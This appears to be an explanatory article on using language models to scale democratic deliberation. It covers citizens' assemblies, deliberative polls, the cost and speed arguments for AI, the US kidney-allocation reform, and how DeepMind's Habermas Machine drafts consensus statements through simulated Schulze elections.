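# Using AI Language Models to Scale Democratic Deliberation and Collective Intelligence

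## What is AI-assisted deliberation?

AI-assisted deliberation is the use of artificial intelligence to help a group of people talk through a public question and reach a view on it. The AI is nearly always a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to read and write natural language, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An organiser might use one to translate between participants, summarise ten thousand written comments, or draft a statement that people on both sides of an argument could sign. People in the field hope that AI could let very large numbers of people have a real discussion before a decision, as only small groups have done so far.

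Deliberation here means discussion in which people give reasons, hear others and may change their minds before a decision. In *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation* (2025), written for the research organisation DemocracyNext, McKinney and Chwalisz require participants to justify what they want the group to do and to listen attentively and respectfully to others. Voting requires neither, since a voter can mark a ballot without telling anyone why, and a careless vote counts as much as a careful one. Opinion polls don't require justification or listening either. Tessler, Evans and colleagues add in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that polls cover only a few judgments and that the answers can shift with the wording of the question.

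The effect of discussion on people's opinions can be partly measured. In June 2025, 175 registered voters from Pennsylvania spent a weekend in Philadelphia discussing state and national policy, and answered the same questionnaire when first contacted and again at the end. Support for defending Taiwan militarily against a Chinese invasion rose from 35% to 69%. Support for free tuition at public colleges fell from 60% to 46%, after participants had talked about what it would do to university budgets. Other opinions hardly changed, and support for term limits for state legislators was 78% both times. An ordinary poll would have recorded only the opinions people held before the discussion. The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University, which reported these results in *America in One Room* (2025), also gave the questionnaires to 502 people who did not deliberate, to check whether the week's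 news had caused the changes.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lottery to learn about an issue, discuss it and recommend policy. Organisers commonly post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations at random, then draw members from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, gender, region and social background. The members hear from experts, campaigners and people affected by the issue, and can usually ask for more witnesses. They then work through the options with trained facilitators and vote on recommendations, to which the government replies. A minority report often records the views that lost the vote.

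Assemblies are slow and expensive. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of an OECD report, found that the average assembly had 90 members and met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks. These averages are rough because only six assemblies in the data, which ran to October 2019, met the definition. Česnulaitytė's *Key trends* put the average cost at about €1.82 million.

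Ireland has used the format more than most countries. Its 2016–2018 assembly had 100 members and considered five topics, including abortion, on which the government then called a referendum. The assembly cost €2.05 million, according to a parliamentary answer by the Irish prime minister in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). That is about €20,000 a member. A later assembly on drug use cost €1.64 million and, according to Oireachtas (2024) records, made 36 recommendations from its six meetings. Most of this money pays for people's time. Mc Donagh's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* lists facilitation, note-taking, recruitment of the sample, media liaison, streaming and venue hire.

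A deliberative poll is shorter than an assembly and produces survey results instead of a text that most members will vote for. Organisers survey a random sample, send everyone balanced briefing material, and bring them together in small moderated groups that put questions to competing experts. They then repeat the survey and report the percentages before and after. Deliberative polls in Česnulaitytė's data average 226 people and 1.6 days. A national event in 2019, the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*, brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend.

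Česnulaitytė had no cost data for deliberative polls. The closest comparison in the same table is the G1000, a Dutch and Spanish format in which 346 people meet for 1.7 days, at a cost of about €72,000. But G1000s are mostly local events, and flying several hundred people to Dallas must cost much more.

For some purposes, a few hundred people are enough. James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, points out that the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. For a yes-or-no question, the usual 95% margin of error is at most about 1/√n, where n is the sample size. That is roughly 10 percentage points for 90 people, under 7 for 226 and a little over 4 for 523, whether the country is Ireland or the United States. The formula assumes a true random sample, and people who can give up a weekend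 are not quite that. Still, anyone who wants to include a million people needs a reason other than accuracy.

### Fishkin's trilemma

Groups that deliberate well usually do so by leaving most people out. Fishkin argues that democratic institutions face a trilemma among three conflicting goals: political equality, meaning each person's view counts the same; mass participation; and meaningful discussion. Familiar institutions achieve two of these at the expense of the third.

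A referendum is open to all voters and counts them equally, but it does little to encourage discussion. A busy person whose vote is one among millions has little reason to study the question, and Fishkin (2019), in *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, considers ballot propositions no more deliberative than ordinary party politics. An open public meeting allows argument and turns nobody away, but participation is unequal. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, in another chapter of the OECD report, cite a large body of research showing that those who come forward are disproportionately older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban. A citizens' assembly does well on equality and discussion, but few people can take part. The European Commission's 2025 Citizens' Panel on the EU budget drew 150 people from all 27 member states, or one in three million of the EU's roughly 450 million residents.

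Ancient Athens faced the same difficulty. The hill where its Assembly met could hold about 6,000 of the 30,000 to 60,000 citizens with the right to attend (women, slaves and resident foreigners had no such right). After a disastrous war that many blamed on skilled orators and hasty votes, the Athenians decided that a proposal passed by the Assembly would become law only if a panel of citizens, chosen by lot, heard the arguments for a day and approved it. Fishkin takes this as evidence that institutions with different weaknesses can compensate for each other.

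The trilemma is a generalisation about existing institutions, not a theorem. Fishkin himself, with the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, has proposed a "Deliberation Day" on which the whole electorate would meet in small groups. If everybody came, all three goals would be achieved. The obstacles are money, staff and people's willingness to turn up, and software might help with the first two.

### The arithmetic of a meeting

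In a one-hour meeting where everyone gets an equal turn, twelve people can speak for five minutes each, which is enough to make an argument and answer one. With a thousand people, each gets 3.6 seconds, or about nine words.

Extending a meeting is not a practical way to hear from a thousand people. If each person spoke for five minutes, the meeting would take 83 hours, and with a million people it would take nine and a half years without a break. *'Generative CI' through Collective Response Systems* (Ovadya, 2023) estimates decades for a million people, which is about right if the meeting stops each night.

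The standard remedy is to split the crowd into small groups, as deliberative polls do. With 84 tables of up to twelve, everybody gets five minutes again, but each person hears at most 11 of the other 999 participants. The organisers also need 84 facilitators and somebody to carry good arguments between tables. Writing lets all thousand people contribute at once, but if each writes 100 words, the result is as long as a novel, and few participants will read it.

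A language model can process a novel's length of comments in minutes, and an organiser can run a copy at every table. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) base their case for large-scale deliberation on the falling cost of including people. Each additional participant now requires some computing time instead of staff time, and the price of computing for a task of given quality has been falling roughly tenfold a year. Their argument about cost is sound, but McKinney and Chwalisz's definition of deliberation requires fellow citizens to hear a comment, so having a machine process it is not enough.

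### What "scaling" can mean

Most people who talk about scaling deliberation mean putting more people into one process. McKinney and Chwalisz call this *scaling out* and distinguish it from four other meanings. *Scaling up* takes deliberation to higher levels of government, especially the international level, where machine translation is the obvious use of AI. *Scaling across* means running more processes, on more questions and in more kinds of institution. To support this, DemocracyNext plans an AI assistant that would help organisers draft invitation letters and procurement documents. *Scaling deep* means giving the results more influence over what governments do. *Scaling in* means improving the discussion itself, for example by using a model to point out viewpoints that no participant has raised.

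The list makes vague claims easier to spot. A city that collects 100,000 comments on a plan it has already settled has only scaled out. McKinney and Chwalisz doubt that AI can help much with scaling deep, which they think depends on patient conversations with officials across party lines. The older record on this is fairly good. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found implementation data for 55 of 289 deliberative processes, and in 76% of those 55, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations. The sample may be skewed, though, because governments are probably keener to document the advice they took.

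McKinney and Chwalisz are wary of scaling out. In their experience, trust grows over coffee and on the walk between venues, and they fear that very large AI-run processes would lose this. This is their judgment as practitioners, and they don't support it with measurements. They concede that some methods could widen the input to an assembly without replacing it, for instance by collecting stories from the public for the members to consider.

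### Collective intelligence and agreement

Besides its democratic aim, AI-assisted deliberation aims to increase collective intelligence, the ability of a group to know, judge or solve more than its members could alone. Collective intelligence is easy to confuse with agreement, but a group can have either without the other. For example, each resident of a town may know one or two streets that flooded last winter. Combining what they know produces a map that none of them could have drawn, and they don't have to agree on anything to make it. But the whole town can agree on a flood plan that misses the street where the water comes in.

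Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, drawing on work by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the social scientist Scott Page, argue that diverse groups make better decisions than uniform ones, including panels of experts, because similar people tend to have similar information. Ovadya likewise thinks that people close to the problem whom nobody has asked often have the insight that would help resolve a conflict. Designers therefore have to choose what their software looks for. Software tuned to find statements that everyone can accept may discard an unusual but important comment, while software tuned to pool knowledge may find the right answer but one that many residents won't accept.

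### The jobs given to language models

Researchers and officials have tried using LLMs at almost every stage of a deliberative process. These uses cover six tasks, most of which people or other tools were already doing.

| Job | What the model does | Who or what did it before |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a person express a view | Turns rough notes or a personal story into a clear argument; rewrites official text in plain words | Advisers, plain-language leaflets |
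| Facilitating | Shares out speaking time, keeps discussion civil, asks follow-up questions | Trained facilitators, simple automated moderators |
| Mediating | Drafts a statement of what a group shares and revises it after criticism | Human mediators |
| Synthesising | Condenses many contributions into themes, agreements and disagreements | Note-takers, software that sorts people by their votes |
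| Standing in for people | Predicts or voices the view of someone who is absent | Elected representatives, statistical estimates of missing votes |
| Checking claims | Compares statements with evidence and flags contradictions | Expert witnesses, briefing booklets |

*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) divides the work differently, into five roles: moderation, translation, summarisation, writing assistance and facilitation. It does not list standing in for people or checking claims. The handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does include checking claims. In it, Karacapilidis and colleagues describe an assistant that combines a language model with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

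The first job in the table may matter more than it sounds, because people who cannot understand an invitation will not attend the meeting, however well it is run. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, an EU-funded project on plain language for migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities. iDem assessed documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations and found that between 92% and 96% of sentences needed simplifying for these readers.

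Much of AI-assisted deliberation predates LLMs. On the platforms Polis and Remesh, participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and software shows where opinion divides and which statements win support across the divide. This analysis uses the votes and does not require interpreting the text. Remesh and similar tools also estimate how people would have voted on statements they never saw, which is a modest form of standing in for participants. Tessler and colleagues see the reliance on votes as a limitation as well as a strength, because tools that make little use of what people wrote can miss the reasons behind a vote. McKinney and Chwalisz describe Polis used alone as closer to mapping opinion than to deliberation. Even Ovadya, who advocates these systems, accepts that a single round collects gut opinions.

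LLMs let participants write whatever they like, at length, and receive prose in return. Mediation gained the most from this, because counting votes can't produce a written compromise. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind.

Mediation still requires people to be present and paying attention, which *Habermolt* (2026) treats as the remaining limit on how many can take part. It proposes using AI agents as representatives, each starting from one person's views and deliberating for that person when they cannot. Speaking time does not limit these agents, but the person each one represents has not listened to anyone or had occasion to change their mind.

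## Why do advocates say existing institutions need AI?

Cheap machine reading would be a mere convenience if existing institutions worked well. Many advocates of AI-assisted deliberation think that they work badly, and that governments need AI to do better. The case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Existing institutions hear from too few people, are slow to act on what they hear, and are losing the public's trust.
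2. Better processes run by people exist, such as citizens' assemblies, but they cost too much to run often.
3. LLMs greatly reduce that cost.
4. Therefore, institutions need AI-driven versions of these processes.

Several advocates argue that existing institutions are too slow. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, a talk from April 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier says representative government took shape in the mid-18th century, when travel was so hard that citizens had to choose one person to go to the capital and pass laws for them. He considers the result a coarse approximation of what people want, and too slow for technologies like AI and synthetic biology. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI*, a research group's plan for 2024, makes a similar complaint about corporations and governments, and adds that it is hard to improve collective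 intelligence as fast as AI is improving. Writing just after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days, the philosopher John Tasioulas and Hélène Landemore also find state regulation slow.

Enríquez and colleagues supply the second and third premises with their argument that each extra participant now costs computing time instead of staff time.

Divya Siddarth, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, comes closest to the conclusion in *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*. Siddarth grants that technology can't solve every problem but insists that it must be part of the solution, "especially when the problem is a technological one". That doesn't follow, because cars are a technological problem too, and Schneier's list of the ways societies control them includes driving licences and traffic laws. Landemore and Tasioulas,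 in *We need to democratize AI*, accept most of the first premise but propose holding AI companies to account through citizens' assemblies, which don't need AI for that.

### Falling trust

Advocates are right that trust in government is declining, at least in the United States. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) cites a Partnership for Public Service poll in which 27% of Americans trusted the federal government, down from 33% in 2025. Enríquez and colleagues cite research that found declining trust in both established and newer democracies.

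We can't tell from these figures why people lost trust. Enríquez and colleagues point to citizens' sense of a widening gap between what the public wants and what governments do. But a government can know what the public wants and do something else. Schneier blames gerrymandering, safe seats and money in politics, and thinks the rich use their power to keep loopholes open. If that is the main cause, hearing from a million people wouldn't change politicians' incentives, because they would still have the same donors and safe seats.

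AI could also make matters worse, because Americans are wary of it too. Gordon cites a Pew Research survey from June 2026 in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. In 2023, New York City launched a chatbot called MyCity to answer questions about business, housing and workers' rights. Some of its answers wrongly stated that the law let landlords refuse tenants with housing vouchers and let employers take a cut of tips. The city has since taken it down. Residents may not distinguish between a chatbot that gives out information and a tool for deliberation.

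### The kidney-allocation reform

Siddarth cites the reform of the US system for allocating donated kidneys as an example of good but slow consultation. A national algorithm ranks the waiting patients for each kidney from a deceased donor. In July 2012, 92,696 people were on the list and there were far too few kidneys, so any change in the ranking took kidneys from some patients and gave them to others. Patients, surgeons and donor families all had a say in the new rules, and a separate organisation simulated the effects of each proposal. Siddarth admires the process but notes that it took ten years, and doubts that it could work for everything.

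Revising the national kidney allocation system took about ten years. According to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, the board of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules, ordered a review in 2003. A notice from OPTN (2013) lists the revision among the board's decisions ten years later. The new algorithm went live on 4 December 2014, about eleven years after the review began. During the review, OPTN said the old system had been in place for over 20 years.

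An AI summariser would have saved very little of that time. The final proposal was open for public comment for 12 weeks in 2012, and an earlier request for views by UNOS (2008), the contractor that runs the network, was open for another 12. There were also few comments to read. *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System*, a slide presentation to the board by the committee's chair, Friedewald (2013), reports 16 comments on ranking patients by expected survival, the most contentious part of the plan, and 8 objections to giving patients credit for earlier time on dialysis, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon.

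Working out what would be fair took most of that time. The first design gave each kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life from it. In simulations, the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties rose from 7% to 23%, while the share going to people in their fifties fell by about half. At a public forum in Dallas in February 2007, Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, objected that the rule would punish him for looking after himself. He argued that if he had let his kidneys fail sooner, he would have been young enough to get a new one. David Robinson, who wrote a book about the reform, told this story in a talk for Data & Society, a research institute.

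The committee eventually dropped that design. It then considered matching donors and patients within 15 years of each other's age, until lawyers warned that this might count as age discrimination. In all it ran more than 50 simulations. Friedewald's slides compare the main options:

| Design | Extra years of life gained annually | Kidneys going to patients over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Most years of life gained, with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
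| Most years of life gained | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching plus longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
| Longevity matching (adopted) | 8,380 | 52% |

Longevity matching reserves the best fifth of kidneys for the fifth of patients likely to live longest, and leaves the rest of the ranking closer to the old one. The committee chose it over the second design in the table so that older patients would keep their chances of getting a kidney, which meant giving up about two thirds of the possible gain in years of life. The committee could have used a language model to explain this trade-off to patients, and perhaps to help program the simulations, but the model could not have determined how many years of life to give up for fairness.

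In a panel discussion published by Hendrix (2023), Robinson recalls having thought of public input as a raw material to be mined like coal. The research for *Voices in the Code* changed Robinson's mind, because people in the kidney debate gradually altered one another's beliefs about what was fair. A quick survey in 2003 would have collected opinions that many of them later gave up.

The network could change its rules quickly when a court case forced it to. In a decade of consultation, hardly anyone had discussed the geographic zones that determined which patients had priority for a local organ, although waiting times for a kidney varied more than twofold between parts of the country. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to somebody farther away. Within days of the lawsuit, the network abolished the zones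 for lungs. The zones for kidneys remained until 15 March 2021, according to UNOS's *How the new kidney and pancreas policies were developed*.

### Consultation and the speed of AI

Even so, a ten-year process is too slow to be useful for most decisions about AI. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimated that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold during a year-long consultation.

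For a 12-week comment period the factor is 1.7. For a citizens' assembly of average length, 47 weeks, it is 8. A model that could manage a one-day task when the invitations went out would have a successor that could manage an eight-day task when the members voted. (For the eleven years of the kidney reform, the formula gives a factor of about a hundred billion, which is a good reason not to extend an exponential that far.)

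The estimated doubling time is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error would put the factor for an assembly between 6.6 and 10. The horizons themselves are less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

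The implications for public consultation are less clear. METR's tasks are mostly software, and recommendations don't become outdated at the rate that models improve at programming. An assembly that specifies safety tests for current models may well report too late, especially while developers are racing one another. There is more time to decide who should pay when an AI system causes harm, because the answer depends less on which model is newest.

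AI would also shorten these processes less than one might expect, because most of an assembly's 47 weeks goes on recruitment, preparation and the gaps between meetings. Faster summaries would not make members available to meet more often. Enríquez and colleagues call deliberation inherently slow, and want AI to speed up access to information while leaving people time to think. For urgent questions, a panel recruited in advance and paid to be on call would probably save more weeks than any summariser, without new technology.

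### Cost

Enríquez and colleagues want LLMs to moderate, summarise, and prompt people to reflect when they first meet a contentious topic. Software could plausibly do all three cheaply, but an organiser still has to recruit a fair sample, find balanced experts, and persuade the government to reply. Meeting in person also means paying for rooms, meals and train fares.

Whether human-run assemblies cost too much depends on the comparison. Schneier mentions that the United States spent $14.5 billion on its 2020 presidential and congressional elections. That would pay for roughly 7,000 citizens' assemblies at the OECD's average cost of €1.82 million each. Much of the money came from private donors, so no government could simply redirect it. Still, a country that can afford such campaigns can afford many more assemblies than it holds, so the second premise partly reflects what governments choose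 to pay for.

### Political and bureaucratic limits

Gordon, who has spent nearly two decades helping local governments get residents to meetings, doubts that collecting views is the hard part. American towns regularly hold public meetings, run online surveys, and let people stick dots on maps. In Gordon's experience, officials gain politically from holding meetings but very little from analysing what people said, so the data goes unanalysed. Some also fear that if they listen, residents will hold them accountable for acting on what they heard.

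This is one practitioner's experience, and it contrasts with the OECD's fairly encouraging figures on how many recommendations authorities carry out. Both can be true, because a government that pays for a deliberative process has usually decided to take some notice of it, while an evening meeting in a school gymnasium may be held only because the rules require one.

Gordon's example of how to earn trust, which doesn't involve AI, comes from Evanston, Illinois. In 2022 officials there learned that life expectancy in the mostly Black Fifth Ward was 16 years below the city average. Before publishing the data, they took residents through it and asked what was missing and what should happen next. Residents then worked with the city on the problem instead of disputing the numbers.

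Micah Weinberg is more optimistic about the technology in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026). Weinberg thinks the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist, and credits AI with letting Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse over 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question. Weinberg argues that governments lack the capacity to manage such tools, and that the constraints are "political and bureaucratic". A public body with few technical staff writes a loose specification, and the vendor interprets it generously. The contract contains accountability clauses that nobody can enforce, and the body either waives its right to audit the algorithm or never exercises it. Deliberation tools also have no established standard or certification, whereas election technology has international monitoring norms.

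Weinberg calls this a recognisable pattern but names no contracts that fit it, so it is hard to tell how common it is. The objection is still serious, because the first premise also counts against the conclusion. If institutions are slow, understaffed and distrusted, they are also badly placed to choose an AI system, check its summaries and explain its mistakes to the public. A council without enough staff to read 15,000 comments would also struggle to check an AI summary of them. Weinberg would spend the next round of funding on AI-literate staff, certification and open-source platforms, and would have participants review a summary before it goes to decision-makers. These measures would add to the costs that AI was supposed to reduce.

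Weinberg supplies a partial reply for advocates, which is that AI could compare a consultation's recommendations with later laws and budgets, and publish a record of which ones officials took up and which they dropped. A newspaper or a campaign group could do this without the government's permission. That would give officials a reason to respond, which Gordon finds missing, though they could also respond by holding fewer consultations.

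### Helpful or necessary?

AI helps if it makes a process better or less expensive, but it is necessary only if no affordable arrangement of people could do the job. The evidence supports the much weaker claim, that AI helps, for particular tasks such as translation, plain-language explanation and sorting large volumes of text. Even for these tasks, Enríquez and colleagues claim only that the components can work in carefully designed settings, not that they already work reliably wherever people deploy them. They treat the need for technological intervention as settled in their opening pages, but later acknowledge that online platforms without AI can support productive exchange at modest scale.

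The volume of public responses is the best argument that institutions need AI, but it is weaker than it looks. Weinberg imagines a government that receives 50,000 responses. At 100 words each, that is five million words, which one person reading 250 words a minute could finish in about 333 hours and ten people could finish in a working week. Sorting the responses and checking one another's work would take them several times longer, but a national government could pay for that on an important question.

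An institution could not pay staff to run a consultation every week in 24 languages, with a personal reply to each participant followed by another round of comments. A process like this needs AI in practice. But nobody has shown that good government requires such a process, and the kidney reform was carried out with only a few public forums and a small number of comments.

An official considering buying one of these systems could start by finding out what happened to the comments from the last consultation. Software would help if they went unread because nobody had the time, but a better summary won't help if somebody read them and no one was willing to make a decision.

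## How can AI write statements that a divided group endorses?

Writing a statement that a group's members will all endorse is harder than sorting their comments. A mediator who drafts one has to guess what each person will accept, choose between wordings that please different people, and start again when somebody objects. Researchers have automated this work in two ways. The Habermas Machine drafts a single statement for the members to accept as their common position. Generative social choice produces several statements that may contradict each other, each representing an equal share of the group.

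Both methods depend on predicting how people would react to a text they have never seen. A human mediator can show a group two or three drafts before people get tired, while software that predicts reactions can test dozens and show people only the most promising. If the predictions are poor, though, the software will pick the wrong draft and the group will never see the better ones.

### The 2022 predecessor

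In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on questions such as whether to lower speed limits or renationalise the railways. A language model then used each group's opinions to write 16 possible consensus statements. A separate reward model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, estimated how strongly each member would agree with each statement.

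To pick a winner, the software had to turn several people's estimated agreement into one score. Economists call a formula for this a social welfare function. Bakker and colleagues used a family of them:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here uᵢ is person i's agreement, n is the number of people, and α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied people get. Suppose three people would rate one draft 7, 7 and 2 out of 7, and all rate a blander draft 5. With α = 0, the formula is the ordinary average, and the first draft wins by 5.3 to 5. With α = 1, it is the geometric mean (the cube root of the ratings' product), and the blander draft wins by 5 to 4.6. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts, and the blander draft wins by 5 to 2.

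The choice of rule made no reliable difference to the average or the lowest agreement in the experiment, even though it looks important for fairness. Perhaps the 16 drafts were too alike for the rule to matter.

Participants preferred the chosen statements more than 70% of the time to those of a model that had only received instructions, and more than 65% of the time to the best opinion from a member of the group. The members' opinions were fairly easy to improve on, because people wrote them to express their own views and not to win over the others.

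In a more convincing test, the researchers sometimes left out a member's opinion without telling anyone. The excluded members were more likely to dissent from the resulting statement. If the model had written only pleasant generalities, they would have been as satisfied as everyone else, so the statements did depend on what people had written.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Averaging assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, replaced the average with an election. Their system takes its name from the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. A session on one question lasts about 15 minutes:

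1. Up to five people read a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person rates their agreement with a one-sentence position and writes a short opinion with reasons.
2. A generative model reads the opinions and writes many candidate statements, for example 32.
3. A reward model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats the process until it has four finalists.
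5. The people rank the finalists themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's initial statement.
6. Each person criticises the initial statement. The machine writes new candidates in the light of the critiques, holds another simulated election, and the people rank the results.
7. The people choose between the initial and the revised winner, and rate the original position again.

*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplement, describes how the models were trained. The generative model went through three rounds of training on its own earlier statements, using only those that people had rated above 5 out of 7 for quality. The reward model is small, with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It takes the question, one person's opinion and one candidate statement, and returns a score s. Training adjusts the scores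 so that a person prefers statement X to statement Y with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s_X − s_Y)). A gap of 1 between two scores means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring statement, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance.

The researchers also tried a far larger general-purpose model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the predictor. It did better than chance but significantly worse than the small model, which had been trained on participants' own rankings. Fluency alone evidently did not make a model good at predicting what a particular person would like, though Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old and its successors may well do better.

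Prediction errors also matter for fairness. Tessler and colleagues (2026) compare a bad prediction to a confusing ballot paper, since in both cases the vote counted is not the one the person would have cast. Language models may be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English, and those people would then lose influence without knowing it. The paper suggests showing participants the predictions and letting them correct mistakes. That seems sensible for a group of five, but few participants would check a ranking of 32 nearly identical paragraphs.

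### The Schulze method

The Schulze method comes from social choice, the mathematical study of rules for combining individual preferences into a collective decision. It gives an answer even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose nine people rank statements A, B and C from best to worst. Four rank them A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B.

| Pair | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
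|---|---|---|
| A or B | 6 | 3 |
| B or C | 7 | 2 |
| C or A | 5 | 4 |

If a majority prefers statement A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, then whichever statement wins, a majority would have preferred one of the others.

The Schulze method compares chains of majority victories, called paths. A victory's strength is the number of people who voted for it, and a path is as strong as its weakest victory. A beats B with 6 votes and B beats C with 7, so the path from A to C has strength 6. The path back from C to A is the direct victory, with strength 5. A's path to B also has strength 6, while B's only path to A goes through C and has strength 5. A wins because its strongest path to each rival is stronger than the rival's strongest path back. In effect, the result goes against the narrowest majority, the 5 to 4 vote for C over A.

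Other reasonable rules give a different result. If a first-place ranking is worth two points and a second-place ranking one, A and B tie with 10 points each and C gets 7.

According to the LessWrong explainer, the researchers chose the Schulze method because it resists strategic voting and handles near-duplicate statements. Near-duplicates are a problem when a machine writes the candidates. If people could vote only for their favourite, ten slightly different versions of a popular statement would split its support, and a less popular one could win. Under the Schulze method, extra copies don't change the outcome in this way.

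A statement can win such an election without the group endorsing it. In the example, five of the nine people prefer C to A, and the rankings don't show whether anyone finds A acceptable. There would be a winner even if the group hated every candidate. The only way to find out whether people endorse the statements is to ask them.

### The machine against human mediators

The 2024 study's 5,734 participants, all UK residents, preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, a modest margin over the 50% that would mean no preference.

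The human mediators had no training and came from the same pool as the participants, so the study doesn't show how the machine would compare with an experienced professional. The human mediators also brought groups closer together about as well as the machine did. The machine's clearer advantage is speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds and the mediators took several minutes. Tessler and colleagues put less weight on "superhuman" mediation than on mediating quickly, fairly and for many people.

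Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg doubt that the ratings measure only the quality of the statements. In a letter to the journal *Science*, summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they suggest that the ratings may also reflect how objective people think the machine is. People may trust it because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models. Researchers could test whether this trust affects the ratings by giving everyone the same statement and telling half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did.

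### Did people change their minds?

Participants rated the same position before and after each session, and groups were less divided afterwards. Participants in a control group saw one another's opinions without mediation, and their views did not converge. So reading other people's opinions was not enough to explain the change.

The shifts were small. At a public talk by Tessler and Bakker, an audience member asked about polarised topics such as Brexit. Tessler replied that the changes were statistically significant but that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected (The GovLab, *The Peacemaking Machine*, 2025). This limits how much a government could expect from AI mediation, because the issues on which it most needs a mediator tend to be the entrenched ones.

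Convergence could also be a bad sign if bias in the AI's statements were causing it. The researchers checked whether participants' opinions shifted in the direction of a statement's slant and found no statistical relationship.

In a session on compulsory voting, none of the five participants had suggested a compromise, but the machine wrote one, which said the government should try to raise turnout without coercion. By the end, four of the five agreed that the government should not fine people who don't vote. The fifth still disagreed and had stopped contributing by the second round. The session would look like a success on a chart of average agreement, and it was one for four people, but the chart would not show that the fifth had given up on the process.

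### How much the minority counted

To measure influence, the researchers used text embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing the embeddings of "Voting should be compulsory" and its opposite gives a direction from one side of the argument to the other, and each opinion and group statement can be placed along it. If a group splits four to one, proportional influence would put the statement a fifth of the way from the majority's position to the minority's.

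The initial statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the revised statements gave minority views more than proportional weight. One likely reason is that people who dislike a draft have more to say about it, and the machine responds to what they write. This extra weight may suit a mediator, who has most to gain from winning over the holdouts, but it would be harder to defend in a binding vote. Tessler and colleagues also concede that their measure of this weighting is imperfect, because a good compromise may introduce an idea that doesn't lie between the original positions.

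Another reason to have the critique round was that participants approved of the revised statements more than the initial ones, even after the researchers accounted for the extra time and effort people had put in.

### Which parts of the machine matter

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system at a time to see what it contributes. Here the simulated election (the predicted rankings plus the voting rule) contributed most to how highly groups endorsed the statements. The machine gets its results mainly by discarding drafts that somebody in the group would have disliked.

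The second round of the compulsory-voting session is a small counterexample, because people preferred a statement that came from the trained writer without an election. But by then the candidate statements differed only in minor details, and one session can't outweigh the ablation.

### The representative sample

The people who trained the machine were a convenience sample of 2,110 from an online research platform, which included too few over-65s. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment as a "virtual citizens' assembly" with a demographically representative sample of the UK population. The main findings replicated, and on certain topics different groups moved towards the same position.

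The replication is reassuring about who took part but less informative about citizens' assemblies, which, unlike the machine, give members days of expert evidence and discussion. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. Participants also don't talk to each other, since every exchange goes through the machine. Tessler and colleagues see some advantage in this, because people may write more honestly when nobody is watching, but accept that it loses the trust and empathy that can grow when people meet. Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" at the talk.

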